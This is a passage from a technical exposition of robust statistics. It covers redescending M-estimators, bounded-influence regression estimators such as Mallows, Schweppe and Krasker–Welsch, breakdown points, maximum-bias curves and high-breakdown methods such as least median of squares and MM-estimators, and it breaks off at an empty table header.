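Whether ignoring distant outliers is worthwhile depends on where the bad data lie. If 10% of a normal sample with known scale is contaminated, half on each side, and the bad values are very far out, the Huber estimator with k = 1.345 has a variance of 1.50. The biweight has a variance of 1.17, close to the 1.11 of the mean of the good data alone. If the bad values instead lie about 2.9 standard deviations from the centre, the Huber estimator's variance is still 1.50, but the biweight's rises to 1.70 because the bad values fall on the descending part of its ψ and reduce ψ's average slope.

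The results are similar for one-sided contamination. With 10% of the data at the worst possible point, the biweight shifts by 0.20 standard deviations and the Huber estimator by 0.18. If the bad values are more than about five standard deviations out, the biweight doesn't shift at all, while the Huber estimator still shifts by 0.18.

How steeply ψ falls matters more than which of the four formulas is used. If an analyst moves r from 7.21 to 3.5 to make the three-part estimator reject sooner, leaving a and b alone, efficiency on normal data drops only from 95% to 94%, but κ* rises from 4.4 to 13. An analyst who checked only efficiency would miss this danger. With r = 7.21, ψ falls a third as steeply as it rises, and κ* stays moderate.

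### One step from the median

The sleep data have a median of 1.3 hours and a scaled median absolute deviation of 0.593. With c = 4.685, the biweight ignores any patient more than 4.685 × 0.593 = 2.78 hours from the estimate. Starting from the median, the weights ψ(u)/u = (1 − u²/c²)² are

| Value | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 (two patients) | 1 |
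| 1.4 | 1.00 |
| 1.8 | 0.94 |
| 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 4.6 | 0 |

The weighted average is 1.26 hours. The Huber estimate with k = 1.5 was 1.38, and the mean without the 4.6 was 1.24. Recomputing the weights and the average until they stop changing gives 1.25.

Removing the 4.6 this way avoids the sudden drop that came from averaging the values Grubbs' test leaves. As the tenth patient's gain rises from 2.4 hours, the one-step estimate peaks at 1.36 when the gain is about 2.5, then declines steadily to 1.26 at 4.1.

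There is another way to take one step, which is Newton's method:

new estimate = t + s·[ψ(u₁) + … + ψ(uₙ)] / [ψ′(u₁) + … + ψ′(uₙ)].

From t = 1.3 this gives 1.25, which equals the fully iterated answer to two decimals. In large samples from a symmetric distribution, one Newton step from the median has the same influence curve as the full solution, because the median's error cancels to first order. A single weighted average removes only part of that error. For the biweight on normal data, the average's influence curve is 83% of the biweight's plus 17% of the median's, so a very distant outlier still has an influence of about 0.22. Further averaging steps quickly reduce this influence.

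One step is therefore enough for most purposes if the starting point is good. The one-step estimate also inherits the starting point's resistance to outliers, which is why people start from the median and not the mean.

### The scale, and a fixed kernel

A redescending estimator uses the scale to set the distance at which it ignores an observation, so it depends on the scale more than the Huber estimator does. With the ordinary standard deviation of the sleep data, 1.23 hours, the biweight's cutoff distance is 5.76 hours. The patient at 4.6 then keeps a weight of 0.45, and the one-step estimate is 1.41. If the 4.6 becomes 46, the standard deviation rises to 14.2 hours, that value keeps a weight of 0.30, and the estimate is 2.68. With the median absolute deviation as the scale, the estimate is 1.26 in both cases.

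The median absolute deviation can also fail. If the sleep data are rounded to whole hours, six of the ten patients have the value 1, so the median distance from the median is zero. The biweight then ignores every patient whose value isn't exactly 1, and a program that divides by s stops. Coarsely rounded data need a different scale, or a lower limit on s. Bad data also make the scale estimate less precise. *The change-of-variance function of M-estimators of scale under general contamination* (Genton and Rousseeuw, 1995) extends the change-of-variance function to M-estimators of scale to cover this effect.

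A recent proposal gets its redescending ψ from a different place. Labouriau (2026), in *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference with an Application to Robust Estimation*, starts from the fact that a Cauchy distribution has no mean, so one can't estimate its centre μ by matching averages. Multiplying each observation by a kernel, a positive function that dies away quickly, makes the averages finite. With the kernel exp(−x²/18), the estimate is the μ at which the sample average of x·exp(−x²/18) equals its expected value m(μ) under the model. The influence curve is

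IC(x) = [x·exp(−x²/18) − m(μ)] / m′(μ).

The product x·exp(−x²/18) peaks at x = 3 and is practically zero by x = 15, so γ* is finite without truncation. Labouriau concedes that the user must still choose a tuning constant, the width of the kernel.

At μ = 0 the formula gives γ* = 3.0 (the paper's figure is 5.5), compared with 1.57 for the median. When μ isn't zero, the influence of a distant observation approaches −m(μ)/m′(μ), which Labouriau describes as a finite constant, rather than zero. At μ = 2, the centre used in the simulations, that constant is −3.2. If 1% of the data lies at plus a million, the estimate moves *down* by about 0.03, twice as far as the median moves up. The kernel reduces these observations to zero, but the zeros still count in the average and pull the estimate toward the kernel's own centre.

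Unlike the biweight, this estimator doesn't ignore distant outliers, because its kernel is centred at a fixed point while the biweight is centred on the estimate. If the kernel moved with the estimate, ψ would be u·exp(−u²/18), which goes to zero for distant outliers. Weighting each observation by a power of a normal density produces the same shape.

Labouriau's simulations are hard to use for ranking the estimators. With 100 Cauchy observations and no contamination, the simulated typical error is 0.23 for the Huber estimator and 0.22 for the biweight, although the variances in the table above imply 0.19 and 0.17. A difference in the scale might explain that. But the simulated error of unbiased maximum likelihood with 50 observations is 0.18, which is below the Cramér–Rao bound of 0.20.

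### Several solutions, and a real minority

For the mean, the median and the Huber estimator, the sum of the pulls never rises as t increases, so the equation has either one solution or a single interval of solutions. A redescending ψ does not guarantee this. For example, any t more than 2.78 hours from every patient's value solves the biweight's equation because all the pulls are zero.

With the 46 in place of the 4.6, the mean is 5.72 hours. The nearest patient is 3.32 hours away, so a program that starts from the mean gives every patient zero weight and can't update its estimate. If it starts from the median, it reaches 1.25 hours. Another solution is 46 hours, where the mistyped value has full weight and the other nine have none.

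The usual remedy is to start from the median. Another is to compute all the solutions and keep the one with the smallest total loss, where the loss is the function whose derivative is ψ. Taking a single step from the median avoids the problem because it does not require solving the equation.

Extra solutions can also be informative. If we replace the sleep values 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6 with 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, the median and the median absolute deviation don't change, but the biweight has one solution at 1.04 hours and another at 6.1. These are the centres of two groups of patients. The Huber estimate is 1.46 and the mean is 2.53, and neither is at the centre of a group.

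Starting from the median leads to an estimate of 1.04, with zero weight on the three patients who gained six hours. If a broken clock produced those three readings, that is the right answer. If three patients in ten respond strongly to the drug, the estimate leaves out the most important result of the study. The estimate would be the same if those three had gained 60 hours, or lost 60. The Huber estimate goes up when some patients do very well, although it doesn't reflect how well they do.

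No choice of ψ can settle which case applies, because the ten numbers are the same in both. An analyst can print the weights next to the estimate and look into every zero. On normal data with a well-estimated scale, the biweight gives zero weight to about three good observations in a million, so a zero in a small sample nearly always means a mistake, a second group, or a distribution with longer tails than the normal. Someone who wants the average benefit over all patients should use none of these estimators, since in the second case that average is 2.53 hours.

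## Why is it not enough to limit the residual in regression?

A redescending ψ can give zero weight to a bad value only if the value lies far from the estimate. In regression, a bad observation can lie very close to the fitted line because it has pulled the line towards itself.

Regression predicts an output y from inputs x by fitting y = xᵀβ + error, where β holds the coefficients. The residual r = y − xᵀβ is the part of y that the fit doesn't explain. In the simplest case, the model is a line through the origin with one input. Nineteen good points have x = 1 or x = −1 and y = 0, so the right slope is 0. One bad point lies at (100, 100). We assume the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

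Least squares gives a slope of Σxy/Σx² = 10,000/10,019 = 0.998. At that slope the bad point has a residual of 0.19, and each good point has a residual of about 1 in absolute value. An analyst looking for large residuals would miss the bad point because its residual is the smallest.

The Huber loss, whose derivative is the Huber ψ, also gives a slope of 0.998. With k = 1.345, it treats residuals smaller than 1.345 exactly as least squares does, and all twenty residuals are that small. Least absolute deviations, the regression counterpart of the median, does slightly worse, with a slope of exactly 1. If the bad point moves to (100, 10,000), the Huber slope rises to 99.997. The nineteen good points together can pull on the line with a strength of at most 19k, while the bad point can pull with up to 100k, so the line always passes within 0.26 of the bad point.

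### Residual times position

An M-estimator for regression solves

ψ(r₁)x₁ + ψ(r₂)x₂ + … + ψ(rₙ)xₙ = 0,

so the pull of each observation is ψ(r) multiplied by its inputs. If the errors u are independent of the inputs, the general formula for an M-estimator's influence curve becomes

IC(x, y) = [ψ(r)/Eψ′(u)] · [(E xxᵀ)⁻¹x].

Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, calls the first factor the influence of the residual and the second the influence of the position. A bounded ψ limits only the first. The second grows in proportion to x, so γ* is infinite for every ψ that isn't zero everywhere, including Huber's. A redescending ψ doesn't make γ* finite either, because an observation far out in x can have any residual, including the one at which ψ peaks.

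In the example, the good points give E x² = 1. At the correct slope, the bad point's influence is 100 × 100 = 10,000 for least squares and 1.64 × 100 = 164 for the Huber loss. If 5% of the data lie at that point, the Huber influence predicts a shift of 8.2, but the true shift is 0.998. The prediction is too high because the point's residual shrinks as the line approaches it, and its pull on the line falls to zero when the line reaches it.

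The usual measure of position in a sample is the leverage,

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ,

where the rows of X are the inputs. It is the amount by which the fitted value at observation i rises when yᵢ rises by 1. Leverages lie between 0 and 1, and they sum to p, the number of coefficients. The bad point has a leverage of 0.998 and each good point has 0.0001.

### Two ways to limit the position

Mallows's form gives every observation a weight that depends only on its inputs:

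Σ w(xᵢ)·ψ(rᵢ)·xᵢ = 0.

If points with |x| above 1 get the weight w(x) = 1/|x|, the bad point's pull is at most k = 1.345. The nineteen good points balance that pull when 19β = 1.345, so the slope β is 0.071. The slope is still 0.071 if the bad point moves to (100, 10,000).

This form also down-weights good leverage points. In least squares, the information an observation gives about the slope is proportional to x², so points with distant inputs are the most valuable in a data set if they are correct. If the point at x = 100 had been good, the least-squares slope would have had a standard error of 0.010, and the weights 1/|x| alone would have raised it to 0.038. Krasker and Welsch (1982) argued that a method can't be efficient if it down-weights distant inputs without checking whether their y values fit the pattern of the other data.

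Schweppe's form makes that check by putting the weight inside ψ as well:

Σ w(xᵢ)·ψ(rᵢ/w(xᵢ))·xᵢ = 0.

With the Huber ψ, the product w·ψ(r/w) is r cut off at ±k·w(x), so the weight changes only the cut-off. An observation at a distant x keeps its full least-squares pull if it lies close to the line, and loses part of it otherwise. But the cut-off can be very tight. With w = 1/|x|, an observation at x = 100 keeps its full pull only if its residual is below 0.013, so a good point that far out loses most of its value to the fit. The benefit of keeping the pull of points close to the line comes at more moderate distances.

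To see how large it is, suppose 95% of the inputs are ±1, the other 5% are ±5, and the errors are standard normal. The distant 5% carry 57% of the information about the slope. These are the large-sample results:

| Estimator of the slope | γ* | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | ∞ | 1 |
| Huber loss, k = 1.345 | ∞ | 0.95 |
| Schweppe, w = 1/\|x\|, k = 3 | 1.98 | 0.83 |
| Mallows, w = 1/\|x\|, k = 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
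| Median of the ratios y/x | 1.04 | 0.42 |

At the same γ*, Schweppe's form is far more efficient than Mallows's. At x = ±5 its cut-off is 0.6, and the 45% of good observations there with absolute errors below 0.6 keep their full influence. With these weights, the efficiency of Mallows's form can't exceed 65% even if k is infinite.

### The Hampel–Krasker and Krasker–Welsch estimators

Schweppe's form leaves w open, and Hampel's theorem supplies it. For normal errors with standard deviation 1, the score is r·x and the recentring constant is zero, so the optimal influence curve is A·r·x, shortened to length b wherever it is longer. This is the same as cutting off r at b/‖Ax‖, so the estimator solves

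Σ xᵢ·max(−b/‖Axᵢ‖, min(b/‖Axᵢ‖, rᵢ)) = 0.

This is the Hampel–Krasker estimator. It has the smallest sum of the coefficients' variances among estimators with γ* ≤ b. Fisher consistency determines A through the equation

A⁻¹ = E[(2Φ(b/‖Ax‖) − 1)·xxᵀ].

The factor in front of xxᵀ is the probability that a good observation at x falls within its cut-off. With a single coefficient, ‖Ax‖ is proportional to |x| and the estimator cuts off the product x·r at a constant. This is the estimator in the Schweppe row of the table, so no estimator with γ* = 1.98 does better than 83% there. As b falls to its minimum, the estimator becomes the median of the ratios y/x, which is 0 in the twenty-point example.

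With several coefficients, the Hampel–Krasker estimator depends on the units of the inputs. The Krasker–Welsch estimator avoids this by bounding the self-standardised sensitivity γ*ₛ instead. Its weights are

w(x, r) = min(1, a/(|r|·√(xᵀQ⁻¹x))),

and it solves Σ w(xᵢ, rᵢ)·rᵢ·xᵢ = 0. Here Q is the average of (w·r)²·xxᵀ. For normal errors that gives

Q = E[g(a/√(xᵀQ⁻¹x))·xxᵀ], with g(c) = 2Φ(c) − 1 − 2cφ(c) + 2c²(1 − Φ(c)),

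where g(c) is the average of the squared error after a cut-off at ±c. The number a is the bound on γ*ₛ, and it has to exceed √p. In the twenty-point example with a = 2, the equation gives Q = 1.11, the estimator cuts off x·r at ±2.11, and the slope is 0.11.

Q appears on both sides of its equation, so a program finds it by repetition:

1. Start with Q equal to the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the sample.
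2. Compute dᵢ = √(xᵢᵀQ⁻¹xᵢ) for each observation, replace Q by the average of g(a/dᵢ)·xᵢxᵢᵀ, and repeat until Q settles.
3. Fit the regression by any reasonable method and compute the residuals and their scale s.
4. Give each observation the weight min(1, a·s/(|rᵢ|·dᵢ)), fit by weighted least squares, and go back to the residuals until the coefficients settle.

Steps 3 and 4 work for any estimator of Schweppe's type. Wiens (1992) gives them with a scale of 1.48 times the median of the n − p + 1 largest absolute residuals, because a fit with p coefficients can make several residuals exactly zero. Wiens also warns that the standard errors a weighted least-squares program prints at the last step are meaningless for bounded-influence estimators. Valid standard errors require an extra regression on suitably adjusted data.

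### House prices in Boston

In 1978 Harrison and Rubinfeld estimated what people around Boston would pay for cleaner air. They regressed the logarithm of the median house value in 506 census tracts on 13 variables, including the crime rate and the squared concentration of nitrogen oxides. In *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, Welsch (1980) refitted the model in several ways.

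| Fit | Crime | Squared nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.0119 | −63.8 |
| Huber loss, k = 1.345 | −0.0110 | −50.4 |
| Bounded influence | −0.0141 | −51.2 |
| Least squares without five tracts | −0.0191 | −63.7 |

The two coefficients have different problems. For nitrogen oxides, the residuals have long tails, but no single tract has much effect on the coefficient. The Huber loss reduces the size of the coefficient by a fifth, which is more than one standard error, and also bounding the influence of a tract's predictor values changes it little further.

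The crime coefficient depends heavily on a few tracts in the city of Boston. Tract 381, in Charlestown, has a leverage of 0.295, more than ten times the average of 0.028. Leaving it out moves the coefficient by 1.59 standard errors. Leaving out five such tracts, 1% of the data, makes the estimated effect of crime 60% larger, while using the Huber loss makes it slightly smaller.

Welsch's bounded-influence fit used a single reweighting step. For each tract, Welsch computed DFFITS, the change in the tract's own fitted value when that tract is left out of the fit, in units of the fitted value's standard error. A tract with |DFFITS| above 0.34 got the weight 0.34/|DFFITS|. Welsch chose the 0.34 cut-off for about 95% efficiency. Tract 381 had a DFFITS of 1.66, so it kept about a fifth of its weight. Its DFFITS was 0.13 after the reweighting, compared with 1.20 under the Huber weights.

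The new crime coefficient lies about a third of the way from the least-squares value to the value without the five tracts. We can't tell from the data which is right, since the five tracts may be the only ones that reveal what happens to prices where crime is very high. Krasker (1980), in *Some Comments on the Papers by Welsch and Hill*, points out that keeping such observations can cause a large bias, while removing them unnecessarily can waste much of the information. Bounded-influence estimation is a compromise. It limits how far the distant tracts can pull the fit towards themselves, so they have large residuals that an analyst can investigate.

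One step didn't remove every problem: Tract 414, which none of the earlier diagnostics had flagged, now had the largest DFFITS, 0.75. Chave and Thomson (2003), in *A bounded influence regression estimator*, found that existing estimators of this kind often could not eliminate extremely influential data in geophysical data sets with more than 10,000 values and errors in both inputs and outputs. The share of bad data these estimators can withstand also shrinks as the number of coefficients grows.

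Position weights matter less when bad observations already have large residuals. Wiens compared six fits to a classic data set of 21 daily records from a plant that oxidised ammonia to nitric acid. Cuthbert Daniel and Fred Wood had removed four days they judged transitional, which lowered the least-squares coefficient for water temperature from 1.30 to 0.58. On all 21 days, the Huber loss gave 1.06 with k = 1.5 and 0.76 with k = 0.87. Schweppe's form with k = 0.87 and w = √(1 − h) gave 0.72, so most of the improvement came from the lower cut-off. Another common weight, w = (1 − h)/√h, gave 1.06 with the same k, so the choice of w can matter as much as whether to use one.

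### Huber's objection

In 1983 Huber argued that proponents of bounded influence were too quick to downweight observations for their position. He returned to the minimax game, this time for regression in finite samples, and concluded that position should reduce an observation's influence only when its leverage is very high, above a bound somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. A fitted value with leverage h is as precise as the average of 1/h observations, so these bounds correspond to averages of five and two observations.

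His simple approximation for the upper bound was to divide each residual by its own standard deviation, σ√(1 − h), before judging its size. The line passes close to a high-leverage point whatever its y value, so even a small residual there can be suspicious. Schweppe's form with w = √(1 − h), which did best in Wiens's comparison, scales the residuals this way. In the twenty-point example it gives a slope of 0.31, much better than 0.998 but worse than the 0.071 from Mallows's weights.

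The disagreement is mainly about where bad data can occur. According to Krasker and Welsch (1983), in *Comment*, Huber's main argument was that gross errors are unlikely to be concentrated in one region of the inputs, so groups of leverage points deserve different treatment from single ones. Take the inputs from the table, 95% at ±1 and 5% at ±5, and suppose 1% of the y values are wrong, all in the direction that raises the slope. If the errors are spread evenly over the inputs, the slope estimate shifts by about 0.009 with the Huber loss (k = 1.345) and by 0.020 with the Hampel–Krasker estimator (γ* = 1.98). The Huber loss is then better on both bias and efficiency. If all the errors fall on the observations at ±5, the shifts are 0.037 and 0.020. If an input can also be wrong, say a 1 recorded as 100, the shift with the Huber loss has no limit.

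Krasker and Welsch's reply centered on that last case. They were surprised that Huber thought bounded-influence regression was not concerned with gross errors in the inputs, and pointed out that his own framework assumed error-free inputs. They also noted that his theory covered only a line through the origin with one coefficient. Another reply, also called *Comment* (1983), praised Huber's paper as a major contribution and partly filled this gap. It rederived his formulas with contamination that shrinks as the sample grows, the approach Rieder developed, and extended them to any number of coefficients.

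The right estimator depends on how the data were collected. Inputs that an experimenter sets and checks fit Huber's assumptions fairly well, but inputs copied from records, like a crime rate, can contain the same kinds of mistakes as y.

### Is the Krasker–Welsch estimator optimal?

Krasker and Welsch hoped to find a strongly optimal estimator, not just one with the smallest sum of variances. A strongly optimal estimator has the smallest variance for every linear combination of the coefficients at once, among all weighted least-squares estimators that meet the same bound on γ*ₛ. They proved that their estimator satisfies a necessary first-order condition for strong optimality, much as a function's slope must be zero at its minimum. A report by Stefanski, Carroll and Ruppert gives a simpler proof.

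The condition shows which estimator would be strongly optimal if one existed, but does not prove that one exists. Bickel (1984), in *Robust Regression Based on Infinitesimal Neighbourhoods*, derived the Huber, Hampel–Krasker and Krasker–Welsch solutions as special cases of one framework and concluded that their optimality was more limited than Krasker and Welsch had suggested. Ruppert then published a counterexample to strong optimality. Hampel's theorem still gives a weaker property under a self-standardised bound, which is that no competing estimator can do better for some combinations of coefficients without doing worse for others.

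Whether the estimator is strongly optimal matters less to a user than the choice of the bound. People turned to the estimator because it limits the effect of any single observation and its results don't depend on units, and both properties hold even if it isn't strongly optimal.

The same report by Stefanski, Carroll and Ruppert extended the approach to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The residual is the outcome, 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability, so it never exceeds 1 in size. Maximum likelihood therefore already bounds the influence of the residual, and only an observation's position can make its influence unbounded.

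### Heavy-tailed inputs

Large inputs can distort the estimate even when no observation is wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs*, also start from the Huber loss's failure to limit the effect of large inputs. They study regressions that may have more inputs than observations but only a few nonzero coefficients. Both the inputs and the errors can have tails heavy enough to produce extreme values regularly.

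Their method works on the gradient, the direction in which a fitting algorithm changes the coefficients at each step. For least squares, one observation's gradient is −r·x, again the residual times the position. If β* is the true coefficient vector and u the error, this equals

xxᵀ(β − β*) − u·x.

The first term contains products of inputs, so heavy-tailed inputs affect it most. It dominates while the fit is far from the truth and fades as β approaches β*. The second term remains and limits the final accuracy.

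Zhou and colleagues estimate the gradient with a median of means instead of averaging over all the observations. They divide the data into blocks, average the gradient within each block, and take the median of these averages separately for each coefficient. After each step they keep the largest few coefficients and set the others to zero. To save data, they reuse the whole sample while the fit is still far off and draw a fresh batch at each step only in the shorter final stage.

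The new method needs weaker assumptions. According to their comparison, theory for the Huber loss typically assumes fixed inputs or inputs with tails about as light as the normal distribution's. Earlier methods based on robust gradients need inputs with a finite average fourth power and errors with a finite variance. The new method allows both of these to be infinite, provided that slightly lower powers have finite averages. The inputs' tails then determine how much data the method needs to get close to the answer, and the errors' tails determine its final accuracy.

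A median of means with five blocks of four gives a slope of 0 for the twenty points, because only one block contains the bad point and the other four agree. However, Zhou and colleagues designed the method for heavy tails, not arbitrary contamination, so their guarantees don't cover such a point. The median would also set aside a block containing a *correct* observation at x = 100, which is the loss of information that Schweppe's form was meant to reduce.

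## Does bounded influence protect against many outliers?

γ* describes the effect of an infinitely small amount of bad data, so a finite γ* doesn't show what happens when a tenth or a third of the data is bad. In *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls that he always wanted a companion number for how far the influence curve could be trusted. The simplest one he could think of was the distance to the nearest pole, which he called the breakdown point. It is the fraction of bad data at which the estimate can go to infinity.

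Huber later compared an estimator to a bridge, in a passage that Loh reproduces. The influence curve measures the effect of a tiny disturbance on the bridge, and the breakdown point is the size of disturbance that makes it collapse.

### Counting bad observations

Hampel defined the breakdown point for distributions, as the largest distance from the model within which the estimate stays inside some bounded set. He used the Prohorov distance, which allows for both gross errors and rounding, but most authors use the contamination model and define the breakdown point as the smallest contaminating fraction ε that can make the estimate diverge to infinity.

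In 1983, Donoho and Huber gave a finite-sample version of the breakdown point that doesn't involve probability. It is the smallest fraction m/n for which replacing m of the n observations with arbitrary values can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

The mean of the ten sleep differences has a breakdown point of 1/10, because one bad value can move it arbitrarily far. In general the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which goes to zero as the sample grows. The 20% trimmed mean drops two values at each end, so it breaks down when three values are bad. A trimmed mean that drops a share α from each end has a breakdown point of α in large samples. The median of ten values breaks down when five are bad.

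Suppose m of the n values given to the Huber estimator lie far above the rest. Each pulls the estimate up with strength k, and each of the other n − m can pull it down with strength at most k. The estimate therefore stays bounded as long as the good values are the majority, so the breakdown point is one half. This requires a scale estimate that also stays bounded, such as the median absolute deviation. If the scale is the ordinary standard deviation, a single bad value can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

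An estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data cannot have a breakdown point above one half, because if half the sample is a shifted copy of the other half, nothing in the data shows which half is good.

Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that redescending estimators also have a breakdown point of one half if their loss keeps growing, as it does for the Cauchy likelihood. The biweight's loss levels off. If it is scaled to level off at 1, and m of the n values are bad and lie together at one distant point, an estimate among the good values has a total loss of A + m, where A is the good values' own loss. An estimate at the bad point has a total loss of n − m, so the biweight estimate moves there once m exceeds (n − A)/2.

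In the sleep data, with the scale held at 0.593 hours, an adversary can move the 1.2, the 1.4 and both 1.3s to a single distant point. The other six values then have A = 2.13, so the loss is 6.13 near them and 6 at the bad point. Four bad values are enough to move the estimate there, instead of five, because the remaining good values are spread out.

Outlier rejection does worse. Consider a rule that deletes any observation more than three standard deviations from the mean and repeats until no remaining observation is that far out. With 100 observations, this rule removes a single wild value. But if ten values lie at the same distant point, they are only 2.98 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule keeps them all. Its breakdown point is 10%. Hampel reports that breakdown points alone explained the poor performance of several rejection rules in simulations.

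### The maximum-bias curve

The maximum-bias curve gives, for each ε, the largest shift in the estimate that a fraction ε of bad data can cause. For a well-behaved location estimator, the curve starts at zero with slope γ*, the gross-error sensitivity, and goes to infinity as ε approaches the breakdown point.

For the median of normal data, the exact curve is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), and the influence curve predicts 1.253ε. The last column shows that prediction divided by 1 − ε.

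| Bad data | Exact worst shift | 1.253ε | Shortfall | 1.253ε/(1 − ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.063 | 5% | 0.066 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.125 | 10% | 0.139 |
| 12.5% | 0.180 | 0.157 | 13% | 0.179 |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.313 | 27% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 0.501 | 48% | 0.836 |

By the rule of thumb from Hampel, Ronchetti and colleagues, the linear prediction of the median's bias should be quite accurate at 12.5% bad data, a quarter of the median's breakdown point, and still usable at 25%. The prediction is 13% too low at 12.5% and 27% too low at 25%, so it makes the median look more robust than it is.

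Using the ratio of bad to good data, ε/(1 − ε), removes most of the error in the prediction, because the pull of bad values that are far out has to balance the pull of the good values. With this ratio, the prediction is only 3% too low at 25% bad data. The correction also works for the Huber estimator with k = 1.5, where it gives 0.58 at 25% and the true worst shift is 0.59.

The initial slope of an estimator's maximum-bias curve doesn't determine the fraction of bad data at which its bias becomes infinite. The curves for the Huber estimator with k = 1.5 and the corresponding trimmed mean start with the same slope, but the Huber estimator's bias becomes infinite at 50% bad data and the trimmed mean's at 6.7%.

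### Bounded influence with a low breakdown point

In regression the gap between the two properties is wider. Generalised M-estimators, such as those of Mallows and Schweppe, limit the effect of both the residual and the position. However, Maronna, Bustos and Yohai showed in 1979 that their breakdown point is at most

1/(p + 1),

where p is the number of coefficients, including the intercept. The limit is 33% for a line with an intercept, 9% for ten coefficients and 5% for twenty. For the Boston house-price model, with 14 coefficients, it is 6.7%, or about 34 of the 506 tracts.

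The Krasker–Welsch estimator shows the cause of the problem. It measures how distant an input is using the matrix Q, the average squared pull of the observations, so the squared pull in any one direction, measured in units of Q, must average 1. Suppose a fraction ε of the observations lie very far out in the same direction. Each has a squared pull of nearly a², the most the bound allows, so together they contribute about εa² to the average. If εa² is more than 1, the average can equal 1 only if Q grows with the distance of these points, and then they no longer count as distant. This happens once ε exceeds 1/a², which is below 1/p because the bound a has to exceed √p.

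Adding coefficients makes the estimator more fragile because bad observations can concentrate their pull in one direction, while good observations spread theirs over all p directions. Estimating the error scale at the same time lowers the breakdown point further. Maronna and Yohai (1991), in *The breakdown point of simultaneous general M estimates of regression and scale*, found that the joint breakdown point is generally much lower than the smaller of the two breakdown points for estimating the coefficients and the scale separately.

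Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, generated 30 good points near the line y = x + 2 and added a cluster of 20 bad points around (7, 2). The bad points made up 40% of the data, above the 33% limit.

| Fit | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| True line | 1 | 2 |
| Least squares | −0.47 | 5.62 |
| Huber, Mallows and Schweppe | almost the same as least squares | |
| Repeated median | 0.30 | 3.11 |
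| Least median of squares | 0.97 | 2.09 |

The largest least-squares residuals belonged to good points, so deleting the points with the largest residuals would have removed the wrong data. The repeated median, which Andrew Siegel proposed in 1982, was the first regression estimator with a breakdown point of one half. It takes medians of the coefficients from exact fits to every set of p points.

A second example needed far fewer bad points. Rousseeuw took 20 measurements of wood density for a regression with six coefficients and replaced four of them with outliers that were hard to see by eye. That is 20% of the data, above the 14% limit for six coefficients. The least-squares residuals looked normal except for one good observation. The available programs for generalised M-estimators gave essentially the least-squares answer, while the residuals from least median of squares revealed all four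 outliers.

### Four estimators that reach one half

Rousseeuw observed that the full name of least squares would be "least *sum* of squares". Earlier work had replaced the square, but Rousseeuw replaced the sum instead, essentially following a suggestion Hampel had made in 1975.

**Least median of squares** picks the coefficients with the smallest median squared residual. For a line, this means finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half the points. If no p points are degenerate, its breakdown point is ([n/2] − p + 2)/n, where [n/2] is n/2 rounded down. The breakdown point depends on p because any p − 1 good points lie on planes as steep as one likes. If an adversary puts [n/2] − p + 2 bad points on such a plane, more than half of the residuals are exactly zero and the estimator picks that plane. For large n, the effect of p is negligible and the breakdown point is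 about one half.

**Least trimmed squares** adds up only the smallest half or so of the squared residuals and minimises that sum.

**S-estimators** minimise a robust scale of the residuals. For each candidate set of coefficients, the scale s is the value for which the average of ρ(r/s) equals ½, where ρ is a loss that levels off at 1. At the true coefficients, a minority of outliers contributes less than ½ to this average, however large their residuals are, so s stays finite. If the coefficients are far from the truth, the residuals of the good observations are huge, and because these observations are the majority, s must be huge too.

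*High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression* (Yohai, 1987) describes **MM-estimators**, which have three stages. The first finds an initial fit with a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimate. The second computes a robust scale from the residuals of that fit and holds it fixed. The third starts from the initial fit and solves for an M-estimate, using a redescending ψ with a larger cut-off. With the biweight, the cut-off is 1.56 scale units in the first stage and 4.68 in the third. The first stage determines the breakdown point, and the third determines the efficiency.

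The efficiencies in this table are for normal errors.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Influence of distant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber loss, k = 1.345 | 0 | 95% | Unbounded |
| Krasker–Welsch | At most 1/(p + 1) | Depends on the bound | Bounded |
| Least median of squares | 1/2 | 0 | No proper influence curve |
| Least trimmed squares | 1/2 | 7% | Unbounded |
| S, biweight | 1/2 | 29% | Unbounded |
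| S, biweight, wider cut-off | 12% | 95% | Unbounded |
| MM, biweight | 1/2 | 95% | Unbounded |

Least median of squares has zero efficiency because its error shrinks like n^(−1/3), as the shorth's does. Rousseeuw saw it mainly as a tool for exploring data. He suggested following it with a least-squares fit that leaves out points with large residuals, or with one step of a redescending M-estimator, which brings the efficiency above 95%.

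### High breakdown with unbounded influence

S- and MM-estimators, like the Huber loss, don't limit the influence of position. The maximum-bias curve shows what this costs.

Suppose the inputs and errors are standard normal, the true slope is 0, and a fraction ε of bad points lies far out on a line with slope t. Let σ be the scale of the residuals around the true line, where every bad residual is enormous. Around the wrong line the bad residuals are zero, but the good ones have standard deviation √(1 + t²), so the scale is γ√(1 + t²), where γ is its value at t = 0. The wrong line wins if its scale is smaller, so the worst bias is

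√((σ/γ)² − 1).

Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler (2007), in *On the Maximum Bias Functions of MM-Estimates and Constrained M-Estimates of Regression*, quote this formula for S-estimators and derive one for MM-estimators. For small ε, σ/γ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to ε, so the bias grows like √ε. The maximum bias curve is therefore vertical at ε = 0, which reflects the unbounded influence.

The table gives the worst bias in the slope. For comparison, the second column gives the worst bias of the median of the ratios y/x, which has the lowest γ* of any bounded-influence estimator for a line through the origin. The ratios follow a Cauchy distribution, so the median's worst bias is tan(πε/(2(1 − ε))).

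| Bad data | Median of ratios | Least median of squares | S (29% efficient) | MM (95% efficient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
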